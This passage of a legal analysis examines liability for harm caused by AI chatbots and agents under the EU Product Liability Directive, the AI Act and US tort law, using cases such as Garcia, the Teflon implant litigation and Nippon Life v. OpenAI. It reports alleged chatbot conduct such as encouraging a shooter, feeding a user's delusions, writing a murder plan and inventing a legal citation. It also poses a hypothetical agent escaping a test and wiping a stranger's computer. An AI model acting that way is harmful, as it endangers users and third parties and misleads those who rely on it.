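A developer can defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the company knew. As under the American duty to warn, a developer is not excused if it missed the defect because it skipped an ordinary test.

A developer might argue that everyone knew models made mistakes but nobody could have predicted this one. That argument would probably fail, because the defense applies only if the defect could not have been discovered. If a model gives a dangerous dose 3% of the time, a few hundred test questions should reveal the defect, even though they would not predict which user will get a bad answer. The defense is more plausible for a new kind of harm, such as a psychological effect that no researcher has described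 and that appears only after a year of daily conversations.

The defense is weaker for hosted systems because they stay within the developer's control after release. The relevant time is either the release or "the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". If researchers publish a method for finding the flaw in March and the overdose happens in June, the developer had three months to find it. Because the article joins the two times with "or", the developer might argue that the release date applies. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which favors the father.

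Manufacturers have a separate defense if the defect probably arose after they sold the product, as when a mechanic damages a car's brakes. Article 11 removes this defense where the defect is due to software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A developer whose update makes its model worse therefore can't defend itself by showing that the original version was safe, though it can still argue that nobody could have discovered the new flaw.

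The directive does not require anyone to supply updates. A developer can decide not to fix a dangerous model, but it may have to compensate the people the model injures.

### An overdose, lost photographs and a tax penalty

Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The overdose is a personal injury, so the father could recover his medical costs and lost wages. He could also recover for pain and suffering to the extent national law allows.

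Personal injury includes psychological harm if it is medically recognized and certified and affects the person's general state of health. A European who developed delusions like those the ChatGPT plaintiffs describe could bring a claim with a doctor's evidence. Distress that needs no treatment would probably not qualify.

Suppose the family asks an AI agent to free up space on a computer, and it deletes 20,000 photographs. This case avoids the dispute over information, because the software itself destroyed the files. If the family has a free backup, it has lost nothing that the directive covers. If a specialist recovers the files for €400, the family can claim the €400. The 1985 directive did not list data as a kind of damage. It also had a €500 threshold for property damage, and Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that this threshold is gone.

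If the photographs cannot be recovered, the family may get little compensation. The directive guarantees compensation for material losses, and family pictures have almost no market value. National law determines whether the family can be compensated for grief over losing them. The directive also excludes data that people use for work, even if they use it privately as well. A self-employed baker who put some of the family pictures on her shop's website might get nothing for those.

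The tax penalty is not covered, because it is a purely financial loss. The father's lost wages are covered only because they resulted from his injury. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will likewise be strictly liable for harm to people but not for purely financial losses. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. To recover the penalty, the woman would need a claim under the EU's contract rules for digital services or under national negligence law.

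### The AI Act and its "intended purpose"

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and supply AI systems. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). For an injured person, the main question is whether a breach of the Act triggers the presumption that the product was defective.

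The Act's most detailed safety rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring staff or for certain medical devices, and cover risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. A breach of these rules could well trigger the presumption, and recital 46 of the directive gives the example of a product without the logging functions the law requires.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends. Courts and regulators would determine that purpose from the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A developer that offers its chatbot for almost anything, but excludes medical use in its terms, can argue that the chatbot has no medical purpose. That argument would be much harder to make for the health edition.

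The same chatbot could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules because of what its developer intended and still be defective because of how people foreseeably use it. The father could still bring his case, but he would lose a convenient way to prove it. Warranty law already gives developers a reason to describe their products broadly, and this gives them another.

The high-risk rules hardly matter to claimants for now, because the EU has postponed them and a company can't break a rule that doesn't yet apply to it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that a package of amendments called the AI omnibus delayed a core part of the Act.

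The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, and these don't depend on an intended purpose. Developers must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. A missing copyright policy would not help the father, because the presumption requires the breach of a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage he suffered.

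Developers of the most capable models must also test them for "systemic" risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Systemic risks include large-scale effects on public health and safety. The father could argue that a developer that skipped these tests broke a safety rule. The company would reply that the rule is about widespread harm and governs the company's conduct, whereas Article 10 concerns whether the product complied. For a single overdose, the company is probably right. The father's argument would be stronger if the same flaw had poisoned thousands of people.

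Even without the presumption, the duties could help claimants. Courts must take relevant safety requirements into account when they decide whether a product is defective, and they can order a developer to disclose the results of model tests it ran for regulators. Complying with the AI Act is a defense only if compliance itself made the product defective.

### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

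The Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for the claims that the Product Liability Directive omits. It proposed the law in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU rules, according to Stanciuc. The law would have helped people bringing fault-based claims obtain evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. Depending on national law, such claims could have included financial losses like the tax penalty.

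Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive the withdrawn proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that people hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari of the center-right replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

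Neither side's argument fully addresses the gap. Someone injured by a chatbot will soon have the same kind of claim as someone burned by a charger, so van Sparrentak's comparison describes the directive that is about to apply. But the AI Act mainly imposes duties that authorities enforce, and a fine paid to them would not refund the woman's penalty.

Harm during testing is a clearer gap, and van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to recent incidents with AI agents, including some before commercial release. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If an experimental agent escaped from a test and wiped a stranger's computer, the developer could use that defense, and the stranger would have to rely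 on national law.

### Which law covers a model released before the deadline?

Which law applies depends on when the product was released, not when the injury happened. The directive originally covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 rules continued to cover products placed on the market before that day. Neither would have covered a product released on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by changing the date to 8 December.

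It is hard to say when a hosted chatbot came onto the market, because its developer keeps changing it. Suppose a company launched one in June 2026 and it recommends the overdose to the father in February 2027. If the company has made no important changes since launch, the old rules apply, and the father again has to argue over whether software is a product.

The new rules apply if the company has substantially modified the chatbot after the deadline, because the modified version counts as a new product under recital 40 from that moment. Product safety law sometimes defines which changes are substantial. Where it doesn't, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

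Correcting a filter in January would normally leave the June chatbot under the old law. Giving it the power to delete files would probably make it a new product, since losing data is a new hazard. It is less clear whether replacing the underlying model would also make it a new product. The developer would argue that it had always planned the change and that the new model makes fewer mistakes. The father would answer that a different model is a different product, even if the name stays the same.

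Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that "any substantial modification or update" after the deadline may bring an older product under the new law. The directive gives only substantial updates this effect, so the warning is too broad if it covers routine ones. Under the directive's definition, a developer that foresaw a dangerous change in its first risk assessment can argue that the change was not substantial, so careful planning could keep a product under the weaker old law. This problem should fade as companies release new models and withdraw old ones.

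The father's country also matters. By September 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, according to Lanphear and colleagues. Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky reports that Germany published the law on 27 October and that Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

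If Austria misses the deadline, a person there generally won't be able to sue a private company directly under the directive. Austrian courts will have to interpret the existing statute in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows. If that still leaves an injured person without the directive's protection, they might be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for its delay.

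Some differences between countries will remain after they have all implemented the directive. Finland excludes the defense for undiscoverable risks altogether. Finland and Sweden have also proposed dropping the word "excessive" from "excessive difficulties", so a claimant there might get the presumption more easily. Lanphear and colleagues, who write for defense lawyers, doubt that the directive permits this change and expect claimants to look for the most favorable country. That may be difficult because, under the EU's choice-of-law rules, courts usually apply the product liability law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was marketed there. A father who lives in Vienna, for example, could not normally get Finland's rules by suing in Helsinki.

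## Who is liable when a model is built into another product or misused?

Suppose the daughter had asked her father's pharmacy about the painkillers, and its AI assistant had given her the wrong dose. The pharmacy built the assistant on a developer's general-purpose model, wrote its instructions and connected it to a drug database. The father can sue the pharmacy, but he may also want to sue the developer, especially if the pharmacy can't pay. The closest precedents concern valves, chains and plastics, whose makers also sell to companies that use them in their own products.

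### A sound press on a dangerous production line

Under Section 5 of the Third Restatement, the seller of a component is liable if the component is defective and the defect causes harm. The seller of a sound component is liable only if it "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the final product, and the integration makes that product defective and causes harm.

The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted this rule in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (Drowota, 2001). Davis worked at a Sharp factory that made microwave ovens. Komatsu had supplied the metal presses, each with a light beam that stopped the production line if anything interrupted the beam. But the line's layout put a robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that beam switched off. Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the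 line, and the press crushed his hand. Davis's own expert criticized the production line, not the press by itself.

Drowota found that every court to face the question had accepted some version of the component rule. Quoting the Restatement's commentary, he explained that without the rule, suppliers would have to scrutinize products they had no role in developing. A supplier participates substantially if, for example, it designs a part specifically for the final product or plays a large role in choosing which part to use. Giving technical advice about a part is not enough by itself.

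A developer that answers the pharmacy's questions about its programming interface is therefore probably not liable. It is more likely to be liable if its engineers train a special version of the model for the pharmacy or decide which model should answer questions about doses.

### Teflon in jaw implants

The best-known litigation over a multipurpose material concerns Teflon. In the late 1960s Charles Homsy, a researcher at a Houston hospital, invented a spongy material for implants. His company, Vitek, used it to make a jaw joint implant and covered one side with a Teflon film from DuPont. DuPont's other customers used the film in products such as pipe insulation and solar collectors. Each jaw implant sold for at least $50 and contained a few cents' worth of Teflon.

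DuPont had told the hospital in 1967 that it did not make Teflon for medical use, and that published studies had found Teflon implants wore badly in load-bearing joints. It made the hospital sign a disclaimer before selling it Teflon. Homsy replied that later research had solved the problem. The Food and Drug Administration allowed sales of the implant in 1983, but by the end of the decade it was clear that the film was breaking into particles. Patients said the implants had worn away the surrounding bone and caused them pain. Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont.

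Bowman (1996), in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation*, ruled for DuPont in an appeal that covered about 280 cases. Writing for the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, he reasoned that DuPont's FEP film, a type of Teflon, was safe in many uses and that Vitek had made the mistake of putting it in jaw implants. A different design "simply would not have been FEP film". He also thought it irrelevant whether DuPont could have foreseen the danger, because a supplier with a duty to anticipate such dangers would need an expert in every customer's line of business. For much the same reasons, he found that DuPont had no duty to warn the patients. He noted that suppliers can be liable if they design a part for a particular use or have some control over the final design.

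One judge, Heaney, dissented in *Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implant Recipients v. E.I. Du Pont De Nemours*, objecting to protecting suppliers who knew how a customer would use their product and that the use was gravely dangerous. DuPont knew of the studies, so it did not need to hire an expert. Heaney would have let a jury decide whether DuPont should have stopped selling to Vitek or given it better warnings. An Oregon jury had already awarded one patient, Judy Hoyt, $468,000 for DuPont's failure to warn, according to The Gray Sheet's *DuPont*, but an Oregon appeals court later sided with the company.

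Another warning to Vitek would probably have changed little, since Homsy knew the studies and disagreed with them. Heaney's point about DuPont continuing to sell to Vitek is harder to answer. DuPont eventually refused to fill Vitek's orders in November 1989 because it was worried about lawsuits.

Even winning these cases was expensive. The House Judiciary Committee's *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits over sales of less than $100 of Teflon and spent several million dollars defending itself. Implants were a tiny market for most suppliers, and many stopped selling to it. The committee feared that patients would have to go without lifesaving devices.

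US Congress' *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998) became law that August. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability of biomaterials suppliers* (2023), a supplier of implant materials is generally liable only if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material did not meet the contract or specifications. The committee's version of the bill also limited the evidence patients could demand from a supplier while it sought dismissal. A court could bring a dismissed supplier back into the case after the trial if the supplier's negligence had helped cause the harm.

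The Act covers only implants. AI developers could ask Congress for similar protection, but they would have a weaker case. DuPont could give up the implant market at almost no cost, while AI developers are less likely to abandon business customers, who are a major market for them. Restricting evidence would also hurt the father more than it hurt the Teflon patients, because he may need the developer's own test results to show that the model was defective.

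### Is a language model like Teflon?

A developer may sell the same model to pharmacies, law firms and game studios, and can't foresee everything they will do with it. A pharmacy that builds an assistant on the model knows its own patients and database, and can test the finished product. If the database lists adult doses for children and the model repeats them accurately, the developer has a strong argument that it supplied a sound component.

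An expert could help the court tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the pharmacy's work by putting the same 1,000 questions about doses to the pharmacy's assistant and to the model on its own. If each recommends an overdose about 30 times, the problem probably lies in the model. If the assistant does so 30 times and the model only twice, the problem probably lies in the pharmacy's work.

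The developer could reply that even 30 overdoses would not make its model defective, because it sells an ingredient that customers are supposed to check and adapt. Raw flour, for example, is not defective just because it is unsafe to eat uncooked. But Bowman's reasoning depended on Teflon being safe in itself, and a model's tendency to make up facts carries over into almost every product that uses it. His remark about redesigning Teflon also fits a model poorly, because a model that makes fewer mistakes about doses is still a general-purpose model.

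The biggest difference is that the developer often keeps running the model. DuPont could not change its film after shipping it, but the developer of a hosted model can change the model after the pharmacy has tested it. Suppose the assistant makes two errors per 1,000 answers in March, and 30 in April after the developer replaces the model. The pharmacy did not choose an unsuitable material in the way Vitek did, because the developer changed the model after the pharmacy chose it.

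Monitoring also gives a developer knowledge that DuPont would have had to seek out. If its records show pharmacies asking millions of questions about doses, its position is much like the one Heaney described. A developer that promises not to look at its customers' data knows less, but it can still test the model on medical questions. Bowman's worry about hiring an expert for every line of business is also less persuasive if a developer already tests its model on medicine and advertises the results.

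### What Google allegedly supplied to Character.AI

The component rule has already come up in an AI case, *Garcia*, which concerns the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI. His mother also sued Google, which replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

According to the complaint, the founders of Character Technologies built an earlier language model, LaMDA, while working at Google. Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left in November 2021. In 2023 Google began supplying their company with cloud computing and specialized chips. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a license to its model, and Google rehired the founders.

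Judge Conway decided that Google could be liable as the maker of a component if Garcia's allegations were true. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, that the app could not have existed without Google's chips, and that the model's humanlike manner made the app defective. Conway held that Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public.

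She also let Garcia sue Google for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. To show knowledge, Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of its own models. On substantial help, Conway distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the terrorist group ISIS had used social media in the same way as everyone else, because Google had allegedly adapted its services to Character Technologies' needs. On this reasoning, a developer that offers every customer the same interface is less exposed to aiding-and-abetting claims than one that tailors its service.

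A Google spokesperson strongly disagreed with the ruling and told ABC7 News that Google did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it" (*Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*). The case settled before a jury could decide who was right.

Conway's reasoning is weakest where she relies on the chips. Chips run whatever program a customer writes, and the Restatement's commentary says that technical services alone do not amount to substantial participation. If renting out computing power were enough, cloud companies would be responsible for the design of thousands of products. The allegation about the model is much stronger, because the model produced the humanlike conversations that Garcia blamed.

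Sayidali suggests in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* that developers could require safety tests or content filters before a customer builds their model into a consumer product. This is sensible advice, but a developer could become liable because it tried to make the pharmacy's assistant safer. A rule for all customers probably would not count as substantial participation, but helping to design the pharmacy's dose filter might.

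### In the EU, the father can sue both companies

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, the father does not have to work out which company made the mistake before he sues. The manufacturer of the final product is liable for defects in the components it integrates. A pharmacy that puts its own name on the assistant counts as its manufacturer, so it cannot avoid liability by blaming the model. The developer is also liable if its model was defective and made the assistant defective, and each company can then owe him the full amount.

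The developer is not liable if it proves that the assistant's defect came from the pharmacy's design or from the pharmacy's instructions to the developer. This defense would have fit DuPont's position in the Teflon cases, so European and American courts might reach the same result on those facts.

A company that pays the father can seek a contribution from the other company under national law. The directive makes an exception for small software companies. If the pharmacy had bought a component from a five-person startup, their contract could waive the pharmacy's right to reimbursement from the startup. The father could still sue the startup.

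### Who is responsible after someone removes the safeguards?

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Suppose a company fine-tunes such an "open-weight" model to create a companion app that never refuses a request. The fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards against discussing overdoses, and the app gives a suicidal user dangerous advice.

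The company that made the app is the obvious defendant in both the United States and the EU. It is less clear whether the model's original developer is also liable. In the United States, the developer would argue that section 402A covers only products that reach the user without substantial change. It could also cite Conway's remark about public technology, though that remark was about a company using similar technology, not a copy of the model itself.

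The user's lawyers would reply that the developer could have foreseen someone removing the safeguards. States disagree about whether a machine's maker is liable when an employer removes a safety guard, even if the removal was foreseeable. In states that require a reasonable alternative design, the lawyers would have to show that the developer could have made the safeguards harder to remove without spoiling the model for other users. They could also argue that the developer should not have published the weights, but courts would then have to consider the effect on everyone who uses the model harmlessly.

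In the EU, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it to others becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not change. The app's maker could not use that defense for the missing safeguards, but might be able to if the original model already made up drug doses.

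A developer's liability for modified versions of its model could depend heavily on its license. Under Article 4, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. Many open licenses expressly allow people to modify the model, so the article, read literally, could make the developer responsible for changes made by strangers. Recital 18 offers developers some protection, because merely making it technically possible to integrate a component, or failing to prohibit it, is not consent. But a license that expressly permits modification goes further. A developer whose license forbids removing safeguards has a better argument that it did not consent to their removal, even if it cannot enforce the ban.

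The directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software protects some developers entirely. If a volunteer publishes a small model and a company builds it into an app, only the company is liable. Large developers may not qualify, because the recitals describe open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and redistribute. A large developer might publish weights but keep its training code private or restrict who may use the model. The exemption also doesn't apply if the developer charges for the model or, in most cases, takes personal data in exchange. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services, but a court could reasonably call that commercial.

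### When a user commits a crime

People can also misuse a model without fine-tuning it, by asking an ordinary chatbot to help them hurt someone. Manufacturers have to allow for misuse they can foresee, such as standing on a chair. But American courts often treat a deliberate crime as the sole legal cause of the injury, even if a company's carelessness made the crime easier. A shop that sells kitchen knives, for example, is normally not liable for a stabbing. The main exception is for crimes that the company should have guarded against, so a hotel that leaves a guest's lock broken may be liable when an intruder attacks her.

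Most of the information a chatbot can give about guns is as ordinary as a kitchen knife. But developers train chatbots to refuse to help with violence because they expect some users to ask for it, so a failure of that safeguard looks more like the broken lock.

In one of the lawsuits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped him.

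Florida law may require less knowledge than OpenAI argues. Sayidali explains that a company there has a duty of care if it creates a "foreseeable zone of risk", even if it did not foresee the exact sequence of events. The plaintiff can argue that OpenAI should have expected some users to seek encouragement for violence, even if it knew nothing about this man. But in *Garcia* the person at risk was the user himself, and a court may hesitate to extend the duty to strangers whom a user attacks. The plaintiff would also have to show that ChatGPT helped cause the shooting.

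What the gunman wrote could decide whether the developer is liable. A developer learns almost nothing from a question about how a shotgun works but a great deal from a description of an attack, at least if a person or software is checking. A company could say that it did not know about a conversation that no employee had read. That is a good answer to a claim of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge, but a poor one to a negligence claim if a reasonable company would have had software looking for such conversations.

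Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports on another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. If this is true, it would be even harder to plead ignorance in this case, because the plan was in ChatGPT's own answers.

OpenAI has a stronger argument about warnings. Warning the gunman would have been useless, so OpenAI would have had to warn the police or the university. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10 million users are planning violence, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, and fewer than one report in a hundred would be correct. A duty to report every flag would send the police to thousands of harmless people, including novelists. The company could have a person review the flags first, but the reviewer would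 have to read thousands of private conversations.

Requiring the chatbot to stop helping does far less harm than imposing a duty to warn, because a novelist flagged by mistake loses only an answer. The Florida suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, and a company with no duty to warn is still not permitted to encourage him. The plaintiff's better argument is therefore about how OpenAI designed ChatGPT to respond.

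Once a victim of crime has shown that a product was defective, Article 13 of the European directive prevents a third party's act from reducing the manufacturer's liability. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security flaw. Proving the defect may be difficult, though, because predictable behavior counts as foreseeable use only if it is lawful, and planning a shooting is not. A victim would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to encourage murder, whatever its user intended. That expectation seems reasonable, but the directive does not settle the point.

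### Dividing the cost of one overdose

Most injuries involve carelessness rather than crime, and several people may share the blame. In another version of the pharmacy assistant example, the developer's model often overstates doses, and the pharmacy switched off a check that would have caught the error. The daughter also ignored a warning, shown beside the dose, to call the pharmacist. The father's losses come to 300,000 dollars or euros. A court considers the developer 30% responsible, the pharmacy 50% and the daughter 20%. The father does not want to sue his daughter.

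American states differ on whether each defendant owes only its own share of the damages or can be made to pay the whole amount. The table shows how much the father could collect from the two companies.

| Situation | U.S. state where each pays only its share | U.S. state where each can owe everything | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | 240,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| The pharmacy is bankrupt | 90,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
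| The pharmacy is bankrupt and only its work was defective | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Autopilot verdict in Florida resembles the first column because the jury held Tesla responsible for only a third of the couple's losses. In the EU, the daughter's mistake does not reduce her father's compensation because she is a third party. If she had taken the painkillers herself, a court could reduce her compensation, perhaps by 20% to €240,000.

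If the developer pays the full €300,000 and a national court divides it in the same proportions, the developer bears €112,500 and can recover the other €187,500 from the pharmacy, though it would recover little if the pharmacy were bankrupt. Their contract might divide the cost differently. Gabison and Xian favor leaving this to contracts, but say legislators and courts must first clarify who is liable, because otherwise the parties don't know what they are bargaining over.

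In the bottom row, the developer supplied a sound model and took no substantial part in building the assistant. The father gets nothing from either company, unless the pharmacy had insurance or his country runs a compensation fund. Vitek's patients were in much the same position after their claims against DuPont failed.

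## Which losses and defences keep claims from succeeding?

A claimant with a defective product and a solvent company to sue can still lose. Defect law covers physical injuries such as the father's overdose, but American courts generally leave purely financial losses, such as his daughter's tax penalty, to contract law. Developers can also dispute what caused the harm, argue that the law protects a chatbot's words, or insist on private arbitration. These barriers affect warranty and defect claims differently.

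| Barrier | Warranty claims | Defect claims |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss rule | No effect | Blocks them if the loss is purely financial |
| Proof of causation | Can defeat them | Can defeat them |
| Suicide as a separate cause | Can rule out damages for the death | Can defeat them |
| Section 230 (other people's content) | Little effect | Blocks some, but probably few about a model's own text |
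| First Amendment | Little effect | Might block claims about words, but hardly those about age checks |
| Arbitration clause | Moves them out of court | Moves them out of court if the claimant is bound by it |
| Federal override of state law | No statute yet | No statute yet |

### A galloping truck and four supertankers

In 1959 Daniel Seely bought a truck for his hauling business. It bounced violently, which truckers call "galloping", and the dealer tried for eleven months to fix it. Then the brakes failed on a turn and the truck overturned. Seely was unhurt, but the repairs cost him $5,466.09.

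In *Seely v. White Motor Co* (1965), the California Supreme Court upheld an award to the buyer of a truck that bounced violently, or "galloped". He recovered $11,659.44 for his payments on the truck and $9,240.40 for lost profits because the manufacturer had broken its written warranty. He did not recover the cost of repairing the truck after an accident, because he had not proved that the galloping caused it. The court said that strict liability, adopted two years earlier in *Greenman*, was meant for physical injuries, while sales law governed the economic relations between suppliers and buyers. This became the economic loss rule, under which a buyer recovers purely financial loss from a defective product in contract, not in tort.

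The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a similar rule for federal maritime law in *East River Steamship Corp. et al. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc* (1986). Companies that had chartered four oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines for more than $8 million in repairs and lost income. One ship lost its normal power in a severe storm, but nobody was hurt and the turbines damaged only themselves. The court unanimously held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in tort, under either negligence or strict liability, to prevent a product from damaging itself. Justice Blackmun wrote that without such a limit, tort law would overwhelm contract law.

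He reasoned that a business can insure against financial losses, or accept a weaker warranty in return for a lower price. Financial losses also spread much further than physical ones. If the charterers could sue, so could the companies that had chartered the ships from them, and then those companies' customers.

Suppose an online shop pays $200 a month for a coding agent, and the agent introduces a bug that takes down the checkout page for a day. The shop loses $80,000 in sales. Because this loss is purely financial, the economic loss rule bars a defect claim, however bad the code. If the shop sued under the contract, a cap of twelve months' fees would limit it to $2,400, or 3% of its loss, and the usual exclusion of lost profits might leave it with less. A badly drafted contract clause or a miscalculated bid that loses a deal would also cause purely financial loss. The rule therefore leaves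 most everyday AI failures to the contract that the developer wrote.

Blackmun's argument about bargaining is weak for this shop because he assumed that commercial parties usually have similar bargaining power, and the shop clicked through standard terms. His argument about spreading losses is much stronger, because one faulty update to a popular model could disrupt thousands of shops and their customers at once.

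The economic loss rule has exceptions. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), the California Supreme Court let a helicopter maker sue a supplier for falsely certifying parts, because the fraud was separate from the supplier's breach of contract. A developer that knowingly published false accuracy figures could face a similar claim. Professionals can also owe their clients a duty to avoid causing them financial loss, so a client could sue a careless accountant over a tax penalty. A user would have trouble extending that duty to a chatbot whose terms include a warning not to rely on it for professional advice.

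Damage to other property falls outside the rule too. If the agent had deleted the shop's customer records, the shop could argue that the records were its property, but American courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

### An insurer tries three other theories

Someone who never bought the AI system has no contract to sue under. The insurer Nippon Life is in that position. It is suing OpenAI to recover what it spent fighting a ChatGPT user in court.

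According to the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed in March, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the company in January 2024 and gave up any right to sue over it. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she couldn't. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT concluded that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The judge denied it, and she then used ChatGPT to draft dozens of other filings. Nippon wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages.

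Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, aiding Dela Torre's abuse of the court process, and practicing law without a license. The complaint contains no claim for breach of warranty or for a defective product. OpenAI promised Nippon nothing, and legal fees are a purely financial loss.

Interference with a contract requires that the defendant knew about the contract and intentionally induced someone to break it. In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss an insurer's lawsuit. It argued that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill", according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). OpenAI added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool.

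Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, objects that OpenAI inconsistently presents ChatGPT as good enough to widen access to justice but also as a mere predictor of words. Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that product liability doctrine makes OpenAI responsible for its tool. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them. The case was still pending in October 2026.

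Product liability doesn't help Nippon much, because it is subject to the economic loss rule. The complaint's own dates also weaken the claim that ChatGPT induced the breach. Dela Torre told her lawyer on January 3 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and she began using ChatGPT for legal help around January 7. Nippon's better argument is that a layperson with injured hands could not have kept up so many filings without ChatGPT. But American litigants normally pay their own lawyers even when they win, and the usual remedy for frivolous filings is to ask the judge to penalize the person who filed them. A court may therefore be reluctant to let Nippon collect from ChatGPT's maker instead.

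Kalish also points out that Nippon sued under an Illinois law aimed at unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services seems to fit better. A ruling on that claim would affect legal chatbots but would not help the online shop.

### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

Warranty and defect claimants both have to connect their loss to the product, as Seely had to with his brakes. A chatbot claimant first has to prove what the chatbot wrote. If the daughter saved her conversation, she can prove this directly, and it hardly matters that the same question usually gets a safe answer. If she deleted it, an expert could ask the same question 1,000 times and get 30 answers that recommend an overdose, but this would show only that her story is possible, not that the chatbot gave her such an answer.

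The developer may still have the conversation and its safety system's assessment of it. A judge can penalize a developer that destroyed these records after it should have expected a lawsuit. Records it deleted earlier under an ordinary retention policy are no longer available.

Nippon Life did not have Dela Torre's full chat history when it sued. It relied partly on the tone of her filings, and on a "scales of justice" icon that also appears in ChatGPT's answers, to infer that ChatGPT had written them. One filing cited a federal ruling, *Carr v. Gateway*, that does not exist at the page given. When someone asked ChatGPT about the case, it gave the same false citation. That is good evidence that the citation came from ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT encouraged her to sue.

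The claimant then has to show that the answer made a difference. Many of the people in the ChatGPT suits were already struggling. In its November 2025 response to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

Statistics alone can show that a chatbot probably caused a particular death only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk. Suppose that in a large group of troubled teenagers, 100 would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot and 150 die with one. The chatbot accounts for 50 of the 150 deaths, or a third, which is too few to show that it probably caused any particular one. If 250 died with the chatbot, it would account for 150 of them, or 60%, and the statistics would support each family's claim that it probably caused their child's death.

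Courts don't rely on numbers alone, though. If a teenager describes a plan and the chatbot improves it, their conversation is evidence about that teenager and can outweigh a modest average effect. California's "substantial factor" test, which helped the claimant in *K.G.M.*, can also be met when the harm had other causes. But the case is much weaker if the evidence shows only that a lonely person used a chatbot heavily before he died.

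### Does a suicide break the chain?

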